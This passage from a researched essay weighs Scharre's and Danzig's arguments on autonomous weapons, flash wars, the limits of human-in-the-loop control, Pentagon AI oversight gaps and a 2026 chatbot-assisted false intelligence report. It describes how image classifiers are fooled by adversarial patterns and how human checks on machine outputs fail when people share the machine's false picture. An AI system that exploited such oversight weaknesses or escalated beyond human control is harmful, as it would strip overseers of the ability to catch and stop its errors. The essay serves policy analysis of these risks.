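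Nancy Leveson, a software-safety engineer at MIT, and three colleagues argued in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, but a system can kill people even when every part meets its specification. NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999, when the software mistook a jolt from the unfolding landing legs for contact with the ground and shut off the engines too early. Backups would not have helped, because nothing had broken.

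Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Designers identify the states a system must never enter, set limits that keep it out of them, and make sure someone or something enforces each limit. She considered Perrow too pessimistic because he thought mainly of adding backups, when designers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling. She faulted the Berkeley school for trusting front-line staff who may not see how their decisions affect the rest of the system. She later cited SUBSAFE as a safety programme that works.

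An engineer using this approach would limit where an autonomous weapon can fly, for how long and with how many missiles, which reduces the damage even when no person is watching. The approach works less well against the central danger. It is easy to write a rule against attacking friendly aircraft, but a weapon that has misidentified one cannot detect that it is breaking the rule.

### Whether the Pentagon meets these conditions

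An organisation's reliability depends heavily on whether bad news reaches the people who can act on it. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), which Scharre wrote with Michael Horowitz and Alexander Velez-Green, cites research suggesting that an organisation's ability to judge risk and field reliable systems depends at least as much on bureaucratic factors as on technical ones.

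Recent audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, are discouraging on this point. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examined the Pentagon's programme for "Responsible AI", its name for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. It found problems with staffing and collaboration at a time when the department was supposed to move faster under a January 2026 strategy. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the main office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the council through which the services were meant to share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped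 with difficulties they had in those months. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. In four cases, respondents said no requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

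Independent testing has shrunk too. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational tests of weapons to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, though staffing later recovered in part. The office was overseeing 173 weapons programmes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that its staff told auditors they now had more programmes than before, or programmes outside their expertise.

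These findings concern offices in Washington, and most of the AI projects are not autonomous weapons. A submarine or an Aegis ship can be well run inside a disorderly department. But crews rely on others to test their equipment and to tell them what went wrong elsewhere, and both functions have weakened. Scharre also thought leaders had to make safety an overriding priority. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) notes that Hegseth has repeatedly dismissed earlier caution about AI tools.

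### What an enemy adds

An enemy who learns how a weapon behaves can exploit that behaviour without access to its software. A soldier who hears an order to attack friendly troops will probably suspect a trick, but a machine cannot question its instructions in this way. An enemy who finds a weakness can exploit it repeatedly until a person notices and changes the system.

Scharre gave the example of researchers who fooled image-recognition networks with patterns that looked like static to people. The networks identified the patterns as starfish or peacocks with more than 99 percent confidence. Different networks often made the same mistakes, so an attacker did not need to know how a particular network worked.

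An enemy may also have automated weapons. Scharre calls the worst result a "flash war", in which interacting automated systems start or escalate fighting faster than people can stop it. He took the idea from the stock market.

### The flash crash of 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, the American fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and quickly resold them. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few people wanted to buy. In one 14-second period, the traders' computers passed 27,000 contracts among themselves. A sale that would normally take hours was over in 20 minutes, and the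 Dow Jones index briefly fell by nearly 10 percent.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices soon recovered. By then, traders across the markets had made more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices, some as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. The exchanges cancelled the clearly mistaken ones.

Federal regulators gave this account in 2010, and researchers have disputed it. In 2015 prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who later admitted trying to move prices by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. A senior regulator said he was "at least significantly responsible" for one of the conditions behind the crash. But Sarao's program was reportedly off during the steepest fall, and he went on manipulating the market for years without causing another crash of that size. Scharre concluded that several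 causes probably combined, as in a normal accident, and that automated trading at least made the fall worse.

Regulators responded with more "circuit breakers", rules that stop trading when prices move too fast. If a share stays outside a band around its recent average price for more than 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. On one day in August 2015, exchanges triggered more than 1,200 of these halts. The rules limit the damage from sudden crashes but have not removed their cause. Scharre wants a person to limit the damage from a weapon in the same way.

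### From flash crash to flash war

Suppose two rival navies patrol disputed waters with armed drones that are allowed to fire in self-defence. Neither navy tells the other its drones' rules, since the other could exploit them. One navy's drones aim their radar at anything that comes close, and the other's treat a radar lock as the start of an attack. Each rule might pass every test its owners run, because the danger comes from how the two rules interact, which neither navy can test in advance.

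The outcome then depends on how each side's machines respond to the other's. Scharre described two booksellers whose programs set prices for the same biology book on Amazon. Each day one program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other then set its own at 1.270589 times that new price. Together they raised the price by about 27% a day. At that rate a $100 book would pass $23 million in 52 days, and this one reached $23.7 million before somebody noticed.

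The same arithmetic can describe shooting. In an invented case, one side's drones answer each attack with 1.2 times as much force, and the other's with 0.9 times as much. The product is 1.08, so the violence grows by 8 percent each round and doubles in about nine rounds, even though one side is trying to de-escalate. If the product were below 1, the exchange would die out. Leaders have more than a week to telephone each other before the violence doubles if a round takes a day, but only a minute and a half if it takes ten seconds.

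Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of military technology, told Scharre that she worried less about a single drone than about networks of them. If one drone's permission to defend itself is linked to other systems, a single border clash can draw those systems in too. Unlike in a stock market, where an exchange can halt trading and cancel trades, no authority can stop both sides, and the deaths can't be undone.

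### How far the comparison holds

Bradford Tousley, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, liked the comparison with trading but did not expect a flash war, because trades take thousandths of a second while even a very fast missile might need 20 minutes to fly 700 miles. He made an exception for cyber attacks and electronic warfare. His answer is persuasive for long-range strikes, but less so for drones already within range of each other.

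A war also requires political decisions that a trade does not. Scharre acknowledged that Pakistan, Israel, Syria and Turkey had all shot down intruding drones without starting a larger war, perhaps because nobody disputed whose airspace it was. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in airspace that the two countries disputed. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike, then called it off. Leaders can therefore stop an escalation after shots have been fired, unless they have already let a machine decide how to respond.

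However, slow human decisions do not guarantee restraint. In August 1964 the US Navy reported a battle with North Vietnamese boats. The battle never took place, but Congress authorised the use of force within days.

Scharre's main example of human judgement is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who was on duty at a missile-warning centre on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, with its highest level of confidence. Petrov thought there was about a 50% chance that the attack was real. He found it strange that the United States would begin a war with only five missiles, and ground radars had detected nothing. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

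*Army of None* says that Petrov saved humanity. Scharre was more careful in his 2016 report, where he acknowledged that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done with a warning of attack. They might also have doubted it. Still, the case shows a person using knowledge that the system lacked, which the Patriot crews in 2003 failed to do. But Petrov had minutes to think, which he would not have had in a flash war.

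There is little direct evidence, since no known war has started in this way. Researchers at the RAND Corporation described a war game about a future crisis in East Asia in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Both sides had autonomous forces, and the speed of those forces led to escalation that the players did not intend. The researchers also judged that machines would be worse than people at reading signals meant to calm a crisis. A single game in which people imagine how future machines would behave can show that such escalation is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

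In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Horowitz, a political scientist who has often written with Scharre, argued that a government that fears losing a war in its first minutes has a reason to strike first, or to let its machines respond without human approval. Leaders then make the political decision before the crisis, when they choose which powers to delegate. But commanders dislike weapons they cannot control, which gives them a reason to hold back. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argued that competition could override this reluctance. He thought military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, but that rivals who adopt AI could still make war faster and harder to end.

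## Danzig's case that military superiority brings loss of control

Danzig accepted that the United States has good reasons to want better weapons than its rivals. But he argued in *Technology Roulette* that having them would not make the country secure, because better weapons do not protect their owner from accidents and may lead to more. Autonomous weapons, Scharre's subject, were only one of Danzig's examples.

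In the summary CNAS published in May 2018, Danzig's argument starts from four properties of the technologies that armed forces are adopting. They are complex, and opaque enough that even their makers may not know why they behave as they do. They are also novel, so nobody has much experience of how they fail, and they interact with other systems, including an enemy's. Danzig expected such technologies to produce accidents, emergent effects and sabotage, so that the United States would lose control of what it creates "on a number of occasions and in a number of ways".

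Perrow's theory of normal accidents also centers on complexity and interaction, but not on novelty, whose effects fade with experience. Commercial aviation, one of Danzig's comparisons, became much safer as investigators studied crashes and published their findings. Militaries in an arms race learn more slowly because they keep many of their accidents secret and may replace software before anyone has used it for long.

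A government can deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, but no threat will stop a foreign engineer from making a mistake. Efforts to deter can even cause accidents. In January 1961, a B-52 that the US Air Force was keeping in the air, ready for war, broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Neither exploded, but a government engineer later wrote that a single switch had prevented one from doing so.

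Danzig also observed that other countries almost always acquire a new technology soon after it appears, and he expected many of them to spend less on safety than the United States. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme illustrates the danger. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

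As more countries field more systems, the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of systems. Ten systems form 45 possible pairs, and twenty form 190. Danzig concluded that countries should expect progress towards superiority to increase the risk of losing control, and that nobody can reliably estimate by how much.

This conclusion holds only if American progress makes dangerous technology more common than it would otherwise be. If China or Russia would have built the same technology just as soon, American restraint would have removed only the American share of the risk. And if the risk is impossible to estimate, nobody can show that it outweighs the risk of falling behind. Danzig wanted the United States to plan for the accidents that the race would bring, but did not ask it to leave the race.

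### Castle Bravo and the mobilisations of 1914

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, the largest of any American nuclear explosion. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would stay inert, but it added greatly to the blast.

Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours and exposed about 665 residents to excessive radiation. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*, the authorities evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen, and the fallout also contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen. The government blamed a shift in the wind, but a much later official report found that the explosion itself had dumped the fallout nearby.

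Castle Bravo fits Perrow's theory poorly because the excessive yield came from one wrong assumption, not a combination of small failures. It better illustrates the danger of novelty. People decided when to fire the bomb, but they relied on a false forecast and could not stop the explosion once it began. A more careful organisation might have moved the islanders beforehand, but it could not have corrected a physics mistake that nobody had noticed.

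In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*, Danzig used the start of the First World War as his example of a whole system getting out of control. Railways, telegraphs and mass conscription let each great power assemble a huge army quickly, so each feared its enemies would be ready first. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia but not France. His generals refused, because changing the mobilisation plan would have thrown the army into chaos.

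The generals had partly created this problem. In 1913 the German general staff had stopped updating its plan for a war in the east, and the head of its railway section later claimed that he could have moved four of the seven western armies east within two weeks. Historians disagree about how much the timetables mattered, since leaders in Vienna and Berlin had already chosen to risk war. The case supports Danzig's claim that leaders can be formally in charge of a system they can no longer redirect, but it is weaker evidence that this loss of control was inevitable.

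### What a person in the loop can check

Danzig found that keeping a human in the loop was "of little and declining benefit". People can judge only the information they receive, and in modern war most of it reaches them through machines. A missile crew, for example, sees an aircraft as a symbol on a screen. Breaking Defense gave the example of software that mistakes builders carrying pipes for insurgents with rocket launchers, in which case the person approving the attack might see no reason to refuse.

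In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Danzig applied this argument to a president who has to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The president has about 30 minutes, and nobody has seen the enemy's missiles take off. Satellites detect the launch, computer models interpret the signals, and officials pass on results from models they probably don't understand. By the time the president decides, the machines may have largely shaped the choice.

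A person catches far fewer of a machine's errors when the same false data deceives them both. Suppose a person with independent information would catch a share *c* of the errors, but the false data also deceives the person in a share *s* of cases. The person then misses *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*) of the errors. If *c* is 90 percent, they miss 10 percent when the false data never deceives them and 82 percent when it deceives them in 80 percent of cases. Better training would help little in the second case, since even someone who caught every other error would miss 80 percent.

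The benefit declines as machines collect and interpret more of the evidence, which raises *s*, and as people get less time to check it, which lowers *c*. People in the loop are also less necessary. According to The Cipher Brief's *The limits of human oversight at machine speed*, cyber operations needed them until a few years ago because no machine could do the whole job.

Other organisations have since reached similar conclusions. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), concludes that human-on-the-loop supervision becomes "rubber-stamping" under realistic conditions. Advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to reduce nuclear dangers, were less dismissive of human oversight. They worried that a human in the loop of nuclear decisions may be "necessary but insufficient" when technology can corrupt the information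 people rely on (NTI, 2025).

Scharre would agree with much of this, as his account of the 2003 Patriot accidents shows. But his argument for the human as fail-safe is about whether a person can stop the system after it has visibly failed, while Danzig is mainly concerned with whether a person can recognise a false picture before acting on it. Stopping a system after a visible failure is often easier, because the evidence no longer comes only from the machine. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado, commanders knew something was wrong because the aircraft was missing and its crew were dead.

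Scharre and Danzig do disagree about how much this second chance is worth. It helps a great deal when harm happens a little at a time, as with a fleet of drones that would otherwise repeat one mistake forty times, but it is almost useless when the first mistake is a nuclear launch or the release of a contagious organism. Danzig's phrase is therefore too dismissive for many conventional weapons.

The argument may be too dismissive even for a nuclear decision. Danzig conceded in the ChinaTalk interview that a president might still have a useful sense of whether an attack was plausible at that moment. Petrov used much the same reasoning in 1983, when he doubted the Soviet satellite warning. Even if every fact about the missiles comes from a machine, a person's knowledge of politics can provide partly independent information that the sensors cannot measure.

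### The false report about a Chinese ship

A more recent case bears on both arguments. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the error for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

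An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). Officials discovered the mistake shortly before they planned to board, but it is not clear how. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) noted that CNN relied on four anonymous sources.

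The case supports Danzig's view of the human in the loop. People were involved at every stage, from the analyst who produced the report to those who prepared to act on it, and no machine chose to board the ship. But for a time everyone involved relied on the same false information. Passing the report to more people added no checks if each of them assumed that somebody else had examined the evidence.

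But people found the error before anyone boarded, which is more than Scharre's fail-safe requires. They probably had time because ships are slow and a boarding takes preparation. An automated system that attacked as soon as it received the report would have left them no time. The incident therefore supports Scharre's case for loose coupling, although the weapon was not autonomous.

How officials found the error matters for the rest of Danzig's argument. If somebody compared the report with the original intelligence, the military could make that check routine, but if somebody just happened to know about the ship, the escape was closer to luck. A single public case is also weak evidence of how often people catch such errors, since those that nobody catches may never be recognised.

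Another case from the war shows that correct information helps only if it reaches the people making the decision. The US military used AI to select thousands of targets but missed a note that one of them was a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. It is unclear whether anyone used target vetting, the military's optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

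### Designing for failure

Danzig saw no way to eliminate these risks, or even to keep them from growing, so he proposed remedies to make accidents less frequent and less harmful. He wanted the Pentagon to plan for accidents, including those that start in other countries.

Danzig also wanted engineers to consider failure and recovery from the beginning, because the country's insecure computers had proved extremely expensive, and perhaps impossible, to fix afterwards. He recommended using red teams more, which are groups of outsiders who look for ways a design could go wrong.

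Some technologies can also have an off switch. Danzig's example was Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. Its makers had set it to shut down after a certain date. DARPA has tried to develop similar switches for altered genes. Stuxnet also shows the limits of the idea. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010, but the worm was not due to shut down until June 2012.

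Danzig reproduced a checklist of six questions from IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Its director, Jason Matheny, who later became president of RAND, used it before starting new programmes. The questions ask:

- how long a rival state or a well-funded terrorist group would need to turn the technology into a weapon;
- whether the United States would regret the invention if others stole or copied it, and whether any lead would last;
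- how foreign intelligence services might misread the programme, and how to reduce that risk;
- whether defences could come before the weapon or alongside it;
- whether designers could make the technology harder to steal, copy and mass-produce;
- which red teams could help to answer these questions, and whose judgement the proposer would respect.

The checklist makes officials consider rivals' reactions before they spend money. But it deals mostly with theft and imitation, and none of its questions directly covers what would happen if the technology failed in American hands. A programme could therefore pass the checklist and still lead to an accident like Castle Bravo.

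### Why help an opponent avoid accidents?

Danzig's most demanding proposal is that the United States should help its opponents control their own technology. He listed shared controls, common contingency plans, agreed ways to report accidents, norms and treaties. His reason is that a virus or an AI system that escapes abroad could harm Americans too.

An invented example shows why this might be a good investment. Suppose the United States has a 1 percent chance each year of a serious accident with some technology, and each of three rivals has a 3 percent chance. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is about 9.6 percent a year. Halving the American risk reduces this only to 9.2 percent, while halving the risk in each rival country reduces it to 5.4 percent. The advantage of reducing rivals' risk would be smaller if accidents abroad harmed Americans less than accidents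 at home.

However, rivals may not reciprocate, or they may sign an agreement and cheat. The anthrax at Sverdlovsk came from a programme that the Soviet Union secretly continued after joining a treaty banning biological weapons. Danzig responded to this concern by pointing to nuclear diplomacy. He told Breaking Defense that negotiations were slow and the results imperfect, but that there are nine nuclear powers today instead of the dozens many experts expected in the 1960s. Governments also gained inspections and hotlines.

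That record does not show how many countries went without nuclear weapons because of treaties, and how many did so because the weapons are expensive or because an ally protected them. Software is also much easier to copy and hide than a uranium plant. Cooperation on accidents may still need less trust than disarmament. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Neither country had to give up a weapon, and both had a strong reason to report such an accident.

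Another objection is that the United States could lose its lead by being cautious. AI may let cyber attackers act faster than any human defender can respond, according to a 2025 essay cited by The Cipher Brief, so a country that waits for human approval could lose. Danzig answered that secrets leak and rivals copy, so no country should count on keeping a monopoly. This weakens the case for racing regardless of the risks, but a temporary lead could still be valuable if a war took place while it lasted.

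*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) is harsher on this objection, arguing that AI technologists are using the pretence of an arms race to discard safety standards that date from the nuclear age. Danzig thought the competition was real, but he also denied that it excuses weak safeguards.

### Reception and Danzig's later work

Scharre hosted the launch of *Technology Roulette* at CNAS on 4 June 2018. The panel included James Cartwright, a retired general and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and officials from IARPA and DARPA. Danzig reached the people he hoped to persuade, but the launch was not an independent test of the report because CNAS had published it.

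The press focused on the human in the loop. Breaking Defense headlined its interview with the claim that such a person "can't control AI", which is stronger than the report's "little and declining benefit". Scholars of AI and arms control later cited the report.

Danzig developed his doubts about human control in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. He argued that machines, bureaucracies and markets all process information beyond any person's capacity. They do so by reducing the world to narrow inputs, such as bits, prices or entries on a form, and then looking for patterns. The idea helps to explain how a bureaucracy left the Kaiser with few choices in 1914, before computers existed. It also means that removing the machine would not give a leader an unfiltered view.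 *The Third Artificial Intelligence*, published by Asimov's Addendum in May 2026, took up the comparison.

In his next major paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security*, written for RAND, Danzig (2025) shifted emphasis and warned officials that they urgently needed to prepare for AI's effects on cyber security. He told ChinaTalk that whoever first uses AI to find software flaws gains a large but temporary advantage, because they can repair their own systems before others attack them. He said the Pentagon needed "to get out of bed" rather than a wake-up call.

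This does not contradict *Technology Roulette*, which accepted the race, and repairing one's own software is a safety measure. But Danzig also saw an advantage in planting hidden attack code in an opponent's systems as a deterrent, which would create the kind of opaque interaction between rivals that he had warned about in 2018. He recognised the danger, saying in the same interview that if an opponent's AI carried out a cyber attack, he would not know whether it was deliberate or an accident like an escape from a laboratory.

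### Where agreement between rivals stands

The United States and China have taken one small step of the kind Danzig proposed. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the same sentence about this in their accounts of the meeting. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* counted this as a win but would not call it an agreement. To verify it, each country would need to know how the other uses AI in its armed forces, which both keep secret.

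Even if both countries keep their word, the sentence covers only part of Danzig's concern. A president could personally decide to launch, as the statement requires, but base that decision on a false warning from an AI system. To address that risk, the two governments would have to discuss how they check their warnings and how they would tell each other about a malfunction.

Talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. A week-long conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting formal negotiations. Russia blocked them, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), and activists accused the United States of also resisting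 stronger language.

The conference met under a convention that 128 countries have ratified and that works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A treaty requiring human control over each attack would address Scharre's main fear more directly than Danzig's, since it would not ensure that people had reliable information. Two rivals could set up the reporting systems and contingency plans that Danzig wanted without the agreement of all 128 countries, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1971.
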